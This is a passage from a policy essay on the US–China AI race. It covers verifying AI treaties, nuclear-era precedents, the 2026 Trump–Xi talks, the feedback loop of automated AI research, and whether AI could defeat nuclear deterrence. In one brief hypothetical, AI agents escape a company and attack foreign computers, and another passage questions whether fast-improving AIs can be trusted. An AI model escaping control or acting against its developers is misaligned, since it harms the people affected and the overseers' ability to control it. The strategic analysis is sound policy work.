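Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later identified two features that make a technology easier to control. One is that outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. The other is that a country's army and economy do not depend on it heavily, so inspectors can examine it without seeing much else. AI in general does badly on both. The same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and inspectors who examined every use of it would see most of the country's economy.

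Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be much easier to control by agreement. Building it would currently require the largest data centres, which are hard to hide, and no economy can depend on a system that does not yet exist. Governments could also keep the data centres that train frontier models separate from those that serve the armed forces, so inspectors would learn few military secrets.

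Their optimism is harder to share for automated AI research. Because AI companies already rely on coding agents, an inspector might find the same chips, agents and engineers at a company improving a product and at one starting an intelligence explosion. To tell them apart, the inspector would need to know how much of the research still depended on people and how quickly the models were improving. Satellites cannot show either, and the company's records of both would be among its most valuable secrets. An agreement that allowed automated research and banned only its final result would be easier to verify, but it might leave only months to act.

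This makes technical work on inspection important. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that would report only whether a company was following the rules. This would address the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, but both countries would have to trust the inspector, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

### What states have given up before

Governments have tried to control a decisive weapon almost from the moment they had one. In March 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run the most dangerous nuclear plants. This would make inspection fairly simple, because any country that ran such a plant on its own would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

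Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. Under his plan, no country could use its veto to protect a violator from punishment, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of American bombs first, and controls afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto. The negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

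The dispute over timing had no easy solution, since either order left one country exposed while it waited for the other. Timing is easier with superintelligence, because nobody has it yet and so nobody has to give it up. But a freeze today would leave America ahead in chips and models, and China might see the agreement as a way to keep China behind. Stalin had a similar reason for suspicion in 1946, because the Americans would still have known how to build atomic bombs after giving up the ones they had.

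The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned an entire class of weapons. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. He gave up little, since the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germs were unpredictable on the battlefield. But the convention did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not acknowledge the programme until 1992.

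The Soviet breach is a serious warning for AI. Moscow broke a ban on weapons that most governments considered nearly useless, so the temptation to cheat would be much greater with a technology that promised dominance. The laboratories were also easy to disguise, because a vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, arguing that inspectors would probably miss cheating and might expose government and commercial secrets. This is almost exactly the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

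There is no clear case of a state giving up a weapon it believed to be decisive while a rival might still acquire it. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990, but it faced no nuclear-armed enemy nearby and the threats that had led it to build them were fading. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, but Moscow had kept control of the launch codes.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defences, is the hardest precedent for agreed restraint to dismiss. A perfect missile shield would have let its owner launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation. That would have been close to a decisive strategic advantage, and both countries agreed not to pursue it.

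However, neither country had such a shield or expected to have one soon. An attacker could overwhelm the defences of the time by adding warheads, usually at a lower cost than the defender's, so each government could expect a race in missile defence to be expensive and leave it no safer. Satellites could also detect the large radars that a national defence required. In 1983 American intelligence discovered a radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation. The treaty lasted for 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build defences against smaller powers.

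The 1972 treaty gives some support to Katzke and Futerman, because it shows that rivals can give up the pursuit of a decisive advantage when both think the race would have no winner. Persuading them of this would be harder with superintelligence, because nobody can yet calculate the chance of losing control of it, whereas engineers could calculate how many warheads would defeat a missile shield. The treaty also allowed a good deal of research, because the danger came from deploying a nationwide defence. An AI agreement would have to stop work much earlier, since a superintelligence might be dangerous as soon as it was trained.

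### What a state can do without a treaty

The United States could try to make its AI programme less frightening even if talks failed. Patell and Guest examine one way to do this, which they call *restraint*. The United States would keep developing AI but commit not to threaten the survival of other countries, even if it became strong enough to do so easily.

Such a promise is hard to believe, partly because the United States would be much more powerful when the time came to keep it. A penalty that seems large today might seem trivial to a country whose economy had grown enormously and which no longer feared its rivals. Leaders also change, so China might trust the president who made the promise but not the next one. It might also expect great power to make any president more aggressive.

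A public commitment is usually credible because breaking it would damage a government's reputation. Patell and Guest doubt this would be enough, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited. They think steps that made such an attack very difficult or impossible would be more convincing. Another option they consider is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. China would then need a way to check that the military's version of the model followed the same specification.

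But the promise might not have to be completely believable. Chinese leaders may doubt that AI can bring such dominance, that America will achieve it, or that it would last. If they are unsure whether a preventive war is worth the risk, a little more confidence in American intentions might stop them from starting one. This kind of restraint would reduce the risk of war but would do almost nothing about loss of control, because the United States would still build the dangerous system.

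Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries share methods for aligning AI, which would help keep it under control. No country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a country that finds a better method has a selfish reason to share it. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about *permissive action links*, devices that prevent people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Sharing alignment methods would not require inspections or even an agreement.

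The comparison is imperfect because methods that make AI follow instructions better also make it more useful, including to an army, whereas a lock on a warhead does not make it more destructive. Governments would be most willing to share research with little commercial or military value, such as tests for deception, so they could start there. Rendall and colleagues also recommend bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety.

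### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Katzke and Futerman consider political will a bigger obstacle than inspection technology, and the talks of 2026 support their view. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up the incident channel. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, Washington could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered the attack. The channel would help the governments manage such accidents, but it would not limit the research that might cause them.

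Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The best-known result is the understanding on military decisions, which Bessent described on CNBC the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes him as saying that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.

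Bessent first described the agreement as saying that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, and later as saying that no "major" military operation should begin without a human. The first version could require human involvement when a drone chooses a single target, while the second might let drones choose targets on their own once a person had approved the operation.

The Chinese account is different again. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported Xi telling Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is broader than Bessent's version because it could include civilian AI, but it describes a proposal by Xi, not a rule that both men accepted. The two accounts are compatible, but they do not show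 that the leaders agreed on the same thing.

The understanding has a precedent from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, Trump and Xi have now extended that principle to other major military operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how this would work. Compliance would be very difficult to check, because a foreign observer cannot tell whether an officer considered an AI system's recommendation carefully or approved it in two seconds.

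Neither side has treated the Shenzhen understanding as a reason to slow down. Bessent said it had nothing to do with the competition over AI, in which America "must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Frudd also reports that on 30 September the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgement in military AI might give the understanding some backing in American law, but neither has passed.

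Trump's position is less settled than it was in September, when he opposed restrictions that might slow AI. After Shenzhen he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But he ruled out any regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and he repeated that whoever wins SI wins. Investors have put so much money into AI companies that a limit on training frontier models would almost certainly destroy that much value.

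His administration has also rejected global rules. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI, but China wants the United Nations to play the main role in governing AI. The two governments could avoid this disagreement by signing a bilateral treaty, as the superpowers did in 1972, and their recent talks have been bilateral.

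The two countries have announced no limits on the development of AI. They have not agreed to cap training runs, pause automated research, admit inspectors or even define superintelligence. A dialogue could lead to such measures, but so far the two governments have agreed only on steps that require them to give up very little.

Their next opportunity is the G20 summit, scheduled for 14 and 15 December at a resort owned by Trump's family, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026), so there are no results to report as of early December. The State Department said on 12 November that Xi would attend, but Diario Las Américas' *Cumbre del G20 en Doral* reported later that month that Beijing had not confirmed it. Washington wants a shorter agenda than usual, according to HuffPost's *Χωρίς ΔΝΤ και Παγκόσμια Τράπεζα η σύνοδος κορυφής των G20*, and has not invited the heads of the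 International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Any progress on AI is more likely to come from a private meeting between Trump and Xi, where they could at least agree on which military decisions require a human.

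## Whether automated AI research would turn a small lead into a large one

American AI companies are probably some months ahead of Chinese ones. In most industries such a short lead would matter little, but supporters of an AI race expect automated AI research to widen it until China can no longer compete. Whether they are right depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one, and on how easily Chinese companies can copy what American ones discover.

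### How the feedback loop works

Much AI research is a search for better algorithms, which let a company get more capability from the same number of chips. Automated research turns this search into a loop:

1. AI systems find a better way to train models, with or without human colleagues.
2. The company uses it to train a more capable model.
3. The company puts many copies of the new model to work on research.
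4. The copies find further improvements faster than the old model could, and the company trains another model.

Most technologies contribute to their own improvement in some way, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They therefore look for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if a company hires no more people and buys no more chips.

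Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), distinguish this software loop from the ones that run through chip design and chip manufacture. According to Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, while designing a better training process takes months. The software loop is therefore the one that matters most to a country only a few months ahead.

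### What the loop would do to a six-month lead

A simple growth law describes the possibilities:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+β)

Here A is an AI system's capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and c is a constant. The exponent β determines whether progress speeds up as AI gets better:

- If β is zero, capability doubles at regular intervals.
- If β is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula gives infinite capability at a definite date, T.
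- If β is negative, each doubling takes longer than the one before. When β is −1, capability rises by the same amount every year.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability. The formula might fit well for a time and then fail as AI approached some limit.

Suppose that the laggard follows exactly the same path as the frontrunner, six months behind. The figures below are only an illustration.

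| Value of β | When | Frontrunner's capability as a multiple of the laggard's |
|---|---|---|
| 0, with a doubling every four months | At any time | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | Three years before T | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | One year before T | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | Three months before T | 9 |
| −1, with a gain of one unit every six months | When the frontrunner reaches 3 units | 1.5 |
| −1, with a gain of one unit every six months | When the frontrunner reaches 11 units | 1.1 |

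If capability doubles every four months, a six-month lead is one and a half doublings, which makes the leading country 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as capable as the other. When β is 0.5, the growth law makes capability proportional to 1/(T − t)², where t is the present date in years. The leader is then ((T − t + 0.5)/(T − t))² times as capable, and this ratio grows without limit as t approaches T.

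The laggard is six months behind in every row. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, an essay about poorer countries adopting AI late, compares a constant lag like this to the gap between cyclists in the Tour de France. On a downhill stretch, the distance between them grows even though the gap in time stays the same.

An accelerating race could look harmless for a long time. When β is 0.5, the frontrunner's advantage stays smaller than it would be under steady doubling until about nine months before T, then grows very quickly. A laggard that waited until the gap looked alarming would have little time to respond.

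However, the ratios depend on the scale used to measure capability. Ord gives the example of chess ratings, which are logarithmic. If a program gains the same number of rating points every year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow by the same factor every year, so its progress looks steady on one scale and exponential on the other. Being "2.8 times ahead" therefore has no fixed practical meaning, and nobody can work out from it how much better a country's weapons would be.

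### What determines β

Ord shows where the exponent comes from with a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Jones's model, progress depends on the amount of research labour, L, and on how much researchers have already discovered:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−φ)

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

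Suppose AI does all the research, and let A be how efficiently it uses computing power. A company that doubles A can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives an exponent of 1 + λ − φ, so β = λ − φ. Progress accelerates by itself if the benefit of extra AI researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

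Finding new ideas has usually become harder. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more researchers. This is good evidence that φ is positive, but it does not settle the sign of β, because discoveries in AI can also add to the research labour, which better crops did not do.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), by the philosopher David Thorstad, may be among the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad argues that ideas become harder to find, that the slowest part of a process holds back the rest, and that huge improvements in hardware have produced much smaller gains in what computers can do. The equation already allows for the first objection through φ but leaves out the second, which may be more serious.

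Suppose that writing code and running experiments each take half of a research team's time. An AI that wrote all the code instantly would only double the team's speed. This is an instance of Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its model, Claude, now writes code so fast that human review has become the constraint.

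Computing power may be a harder bottleneck to remove. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of its products, while the rest went to experiments and other training. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips, many of them might have to wait to test their ideas. However, they might also choose better experiments and need to run fewer. One study of how far research labour can replace computing power had inconclusive results.

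Other limits could make rapid progress short-lived. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI engineers can make it at most twice as efficient. AI also learns most easily when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid acceleration is more likely in the near term in such narrow skills than across the whole economy. A frontrunner might then gain an enormous lead in software while remaining only slightly ahead in fields that depend on slow experiments or hard-to-judge decisions.

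Ord adds a limit that the growth law leaves out because it treats improvement as continuous. In practice, a company has to design and train each new model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. If it cannot fall below some minimum, capability cannot become infinite by any date, no matter how much each generation improves on the last.

He finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would instead pass through several phases. Progress would speed up as AI took over from people and the generation time fell. It would then settle into regular but much faster doublings, and finally slow down as AI approached some ceiling.

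This could still turn a small lead into a large one. If the doubling time fell from four months to one month, a frontrunner six months ahead would go from having 2.8 times the laggard's capability to having 64 times. The ratio would stay at 64 until the frontrunner neared the ceiling, and then the laggard would catch up. Even an advantage that lasted only a year or two could matter greatly if the frontrunner used it to do something its rival could not undo.

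Even a constant speed-up would make a lead more valuable. Ord imagines automated research making progress ten times faster, with no further acceleration. A rival six months behind would then be missing progress that used to take five years.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues have made one of the few attempts to estimate whether the loop can already sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests.

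They first estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year. This suggests that research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same pace. Past data imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must therefore make AI useful enough to double research effort, or increase it by about 15% for each point.

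The actual gain seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, engineers at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point. They would have needed to become roughly ten times as productive to reach the threshold.

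The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and engineers' work is only part of what research requires. But the figure is an average, and recent improvements have probably helped research more than earlier ones. The result suggests that β is still below zero if staff and computing power stay constant, but that it is rising. The researchers stress that their data are poor and that a self-sustaining acceleration could begin soon.

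AI can improve rapidly even while β is negative, because companies keep adding people and chips. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. A country's lead now depends heavily on how fast it can add computing power, which helps explain why American policy has concentrated on chips.

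AI companies have published several other measures of automated research, and METR, a non-profit research organisation, has surveyed technical workers. Most of these measures are rising quickly.

| Measure | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August | Anthropic rated the work itself, using its own models |
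| Code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day | About eight times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | More code does not mean equally more progress |
| Claude's research decisions compared with those of human researchers | The AI's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025 | Anthropic ran the comparison on its own model |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing power used for AI coding | A 100-fold increase in six months, reported in July 2026 | It measures spending, and the starting share may have been tiny |
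| Technical workers' estimates of how much AI increases their productivity | Between 1.4 and 2 times in METR's 2026 survey | People may misjudge their own productivity |

Anthropic's index measures how much of the company's research Claude leads, under human supervision, but not how much sooner that research is finished. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and the rest went at its old pace, the company would finish its research only about a third faster. Claude also helps with the other work, so the true effect could be larger, but Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress.

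In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still decide what to study. Such a system could save researchers a great deal of time without making AI research self-sustaining.

Outsiders cannot easily check such claims. Public tests show what a model can do, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that they cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Measuring that requires records from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI labour, and Ord suggests that governments require companies to report their generation times.

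Ord shows that even good measurements over a short period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the strength of the feedback loop may change later. If a model's capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, progress would clearly be accelerating, but nobody could tell from those figures how far it would go.

Forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. In August 2025 a group of experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave it 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor. This could happen without the growth of effective compute tripling, since an AI might replace human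 researchers while each improvement still became harder than the last.

### How a lead could grow without an intelligence explosion

A lead can also grow through ordinary business. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models two competing economies and finds that an intelligence explosion is sufficient for lasting dominance but not necessary. A country with better AI might sell more of it, learn from how customers use it, and spend the profits on more data centres. Each step would make the next one easier, even if AI did none of the research.

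Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions, because nobody knows the true values. In some, the laggard caught up by copying technology or because the frontrunner could not invest its profits quickly enough. In others, even a modest lead grew into extreme economic dominance. The laggard did much better if it responded while the gap was small, and could often delay or prevent a lead based on sales and investment. Leads based on an intelligence explosion were generally resistant to intervention once established.

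The simulations show ways dominance could arise, but they are weak evidence of how likely it is. The model assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly, that it works reliably and that nobody loses control of it. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, and slower adoption by businesses would weaken the commercial loop in particular.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about economic growth. If AI makes larger economies grow faster than smaller ones, the largest could eventually produce over 99% of the world's output. But the United States has only about a quarter of the world economy today, so the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States would need more than half of world output, either alone after developing AGI or together with its allies, and would have to stop its rivals from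 copying its technology. Such copying is the most convincing objection to the argument, according to the essay.

### How a laggard could catch up

In every example so far, the laggard makes its own discoveries. A country that copies can shorten the gap, and copying helps more when progress is fast. If AI capability doubled every month, cutting a six-month delay to two months would reduce the frontrunner's advantage from a factor of 64 to a factor of 4.

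Stealing a model's weights is the fastest way to catch up, but the thief also needs chips to run the copy. With a tenth as many chips, the thief could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers and would probably start to fall behind again. The copy would also soon be out of date. If the frontrunner's AI doubled in capability every month, a three-month-old copy would be only an eighth as capable. The thief might therefore need to steal repeatedly or, as Aschenbrenner fears, use the first stolen model to start its own loop of automated AI research.

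Distillation is easier, because any company that can use a rival's model can collect its answers and train on them. ChinaTalk estimates that without distillation and other kinds of copying, the Chinese laboratories' delay of six or seven months would roughly double. With a doubling every four months, the longer delay would raise America's advantage from about three times to about ten times, even without an intelligence explosion.

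Laggards can also learn from published research, sometimes from very little of it. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it spent more computing power on an answer. Forethought thinks even this announcement made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training techniques to make its R1 model.

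Open-weight models, which anyone can download, spread capabilities further. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they were about four months behind the best closed models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024 but still a small gap. The report also cites a public contest in which people vote for the better of two answers. Anthropic's best model was rated 1,503 and Alibaba's 1,449, which implies that people would prefer Anthropic's about 58% of the time.

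These figures are better evidence about products than about automated research. People may like a model's answers almost as much as its rival's even if the model is much worse at running experiments for several days. A small difference in research ability could also matter more than a large difference in conversational ability if the feedback loop became strong.

### Whether secrecy would protect the lead

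A frontrunner that kept its best model for its own researchers would stop some kinds of copying entirely, because competitors cannot distil a model without seeing its answers or download weights that have not been released. If the company also stopped publishing its results, competitors would lose that source of new methods, though engineers who left to join them could still take ideas with them.

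Rivals could still steal the technology, and a secret model would be an especially attractive target. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Their view is most plausible while hundreds of people work on a project, since any of them might talk, change jobs or spy for another government.

Automated research could make spying harder. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks would fall sharply once AI systems did all the work, because human employees would no longer know the important secrets. The commenter also thinks a frontrunner deep into an intelligence explosion would be much harder to hack and could easily stop its AIs from leaking.

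This argument is stronger for human spies than for the AI systems themselves, because it assumes the developer can trust its AIs completely at a time when they are improving too fast for people to follow. It also applies only after AI has taken over the research. Until then, the developer would still employ people who understood its methods, and a theft could give the laggard an automated researcher of its own.

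Secrecy also costs money, because AI companies sell access to their models partly to pay for chips. An American company that stopped selling would lose customers to its competitors. The US government could order all American companies to withhold their best models, but they would earn less and might lose their foreign markets to Chinese companies. Investors, who already finance much of the industry's spending, might make up some of the loss.

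Secrets would be even harder to keep once AI was producing physical goods, because a rival can buy a robot or a phone and take it apart. Forethought also points out that most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would earn the most from AI by using it abroad. If a German factory used an American AI to learn how to build better robots, other companies could learn from the factory.

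A company could avoid much of the cost by selling older models and keeping the newest for its own research. Rivals could still distil the older models, but they would be copying models the company had already improved on. The extra delay would give the company a modest advantage at today's pace of progress and a very large one during an intelligence explosion.

This partial secrecy would also make the lead hard to measure. Epoch AI's four-month estimate and Stanford HAI's comparisons cover models that people outside the companies can use. They would barely change if a company had a much better model that it used only for its own research.

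## Whether a large lead would amount to dominance over a nuclear-armed rival

Even if automated research gave the United States a large lead over China, China would still have its nuclear weapons, and the United States would need a way to overcome them to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Aschenbrenner expects a leading state to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. The political scientist James Fearon makes the strongest case against this view in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

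### What nuclear weapons protect

Fearon starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's idea that a country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. This helps weak countries most. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. America's far larger arsenal has not enabled it to stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

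Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, as it probably would if its government's survival were at stake.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) reach a similar conclusion in their *Foreign Affairs* article *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*. They point out that the American economy is almost 15 times as large as Russia's and almost 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, but Washington struggles to get its way with either country.

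To escape this constraint, a leading state would have to remove its rival's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. It could destroy the weapons, stop the order to fire from reaching them, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Strategists call an attack that destroys a rival's entire nuclear arsenal a *splendid first strike*. Missile silos stay in one place, so the hardest targets to find are submarines and the missiles that Russia and China carry on large trucks.

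AI might find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors. Sonar picks up sound, magnetic sensors detect how a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and satellite radar can sometimes see the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects AI to make huge networks of radar satellites affordable by the mid-2030s. He would add satellites with lasers, which in clear weather could detect even a stationary submarine up to 200 metres down. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine.

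Submarines are very difficult to find in the ocean. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said that the search covers tens of millions of square miles, that radar hardly penetrates seawater, and that only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Most underwater drones cannot operate for long, and some sensors would have to sit in waters where the rival could sabotage them.

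The rival could also make its submarines harder to find by jamming sensors, playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keeping its boats in defended waters near home. Fearon passes on a suggestion that, if the oceans did become transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

The Cold War offers some evidence on both sides. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, so the US advantage lasted for years. But according to Winter-Levy, it never came close to allowing a splendid first strike.

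AI could make such a gap much wider. A paper on OpenAI's website describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times faster from 2030. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, sensing technology would already be fifty years beyond the level expected when that submarine retires. This is a thought experiment, but the weakness it describes is real because navies keep submarines for decades. The danger is greater for the United States than for Russia or China because it keeps a much larger share of its warheads at sea.

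AI looks better suited to finding missile trucks. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China's military parades supply pictures that could train a system to recognise the launchers. The system would only need to narrow each truck's location to an area small enough for the attacker to bombard with nuclear warheads.

However, the attacker would have to find every launcher deep inside enemy territory and destroy them all within minutes or hours, while also attacking the submarines and silos. The rival could cover roads with netting, build decoys, drive the trucks faster or use their radios less. Many of these countermeasures are simple, so a country with weaker AI could still use them. The RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks AI may help the hider more than the seeker. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications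 of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports his view that it could act as a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective.

### Shooting down the missiles

If a first strike had destroyed most of a rival's missiles, a missile defence would only have to stop the rest. But it would still have to detect each launch, distinguish warheads from decoys and hit objects travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, in less than half an hour. Adding missiles has usually been cheaper than adding interceptors, as the superpowers recognised in 1972.

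Pimpale thinks AI could reverse this. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. If AI did most of the design and engineering, the interceptor might cost only $100,000, while a rival without such AI would still pay $1 million for each missile. The leading state could then afford to keep tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

Pimpale's own evidence points to smaller savings. In the example, interceptors become a hundred times cheaper, but he forecasts only a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware, which would make an interceptor as expensive as a missile. Cheap decoys would then still favour the attacker. He also cites the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where building and launching make up 31% to 51% of spending. Even if AI did all the other work for free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. He expects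 more savings from cheaper components and automating the paperwork of defence contracts, but they would have to be very large.

Even a perfect missile defence would not stop every nuclear weapon. Fearon suggests that a rival could smuggle small bombs into the country in advance, or release underwater vehicles near its ports. Ukraine showed that a country can smuggle weapons deep into hostile territory when it attacked Russian airfields with drones hidden inside Russia. Russia has also developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances underwater, where no missile defence could reach it.

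### Attacking the command system

A state might instead try to stop a rival's leaders from ordering retaliation. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems, and also the hardest to assess. American nuclear command includes more than 150 systems, from early-warning satellites to radio stations. Hackers may find more ways in as governments replace analogue equipment with digital.

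To be sure of success, an attacker would need to get into the rival's networks and stay there unnoticed, possibly for years. Testing its software on those networks might look like the beginning of a nuclear attack, so it would have to practise on a model of them built from incomplete intelligence. The rival could use AI to find and repair its own weaknesses, keep important systems disconnected from outside networks, and send orders in codes printed on paper.

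Stopping leaders from giving orders might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that a nuclear attack had destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built the Dead Hand system to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Fearon adds that engineers would eventually repair a disabled command system, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then. Cyberattack alone is therefore more useful for gaining time than for disarming a rival.

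### New weapons and autonomous forces

A leading state might also use AI to invent weapons for disarming its rival. Delaney considers swarms of tiny drones that would jam missile launch mechanisms with small explosions. He doubts that they would reach every weapon and thinks dozens of warheads might survive.

Greater accuracy could also make a first strike more tempting because a very accurate missile can destroy a silo with a much smaller nuclear explosion. Pimpale argues that a strike with such missiles might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, so leaders would have fewer moral objections to ordering it. But the smaller explosions would not make those leaders any safer from the weapons that the strike missed.

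New weapons also need factories, trained crews and tactics. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm would require thousands of further decisions by people and organisations with conflicting interests. AI could help with many of these decisions, and automated factories would remove some of the delay. However, a rival might spot the new factories by satellite, which would give it time to respond.

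Massed drones and robots could still win conventional wars. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But an army of robots that invaded China would face the same nuclear threat as an army of people. Fearon thinks autonomous forces would matter more in disputes over territory that neither side would risk nuclear war for. He suspects they would favour the defender, because attackers have to cross open ground, which better targeting makes more dangerous.

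*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* raises the possibility that a leading state could use what strategists call *salami-slicing*, taking many small steps, none of which seemed worth a nuclear war, until its rival had little left to defend. This seems more plausible than a splendid first strike, because it doesn't require perfect intelligence or timing. The rival could resist by threatening to escalate, and its threats would become more believable as the steps came closer to its vital interests. It would probably keep its government and main territory, but it might lose its allies, markets and influence over nearby countries.

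### How sure an attacker would have to be

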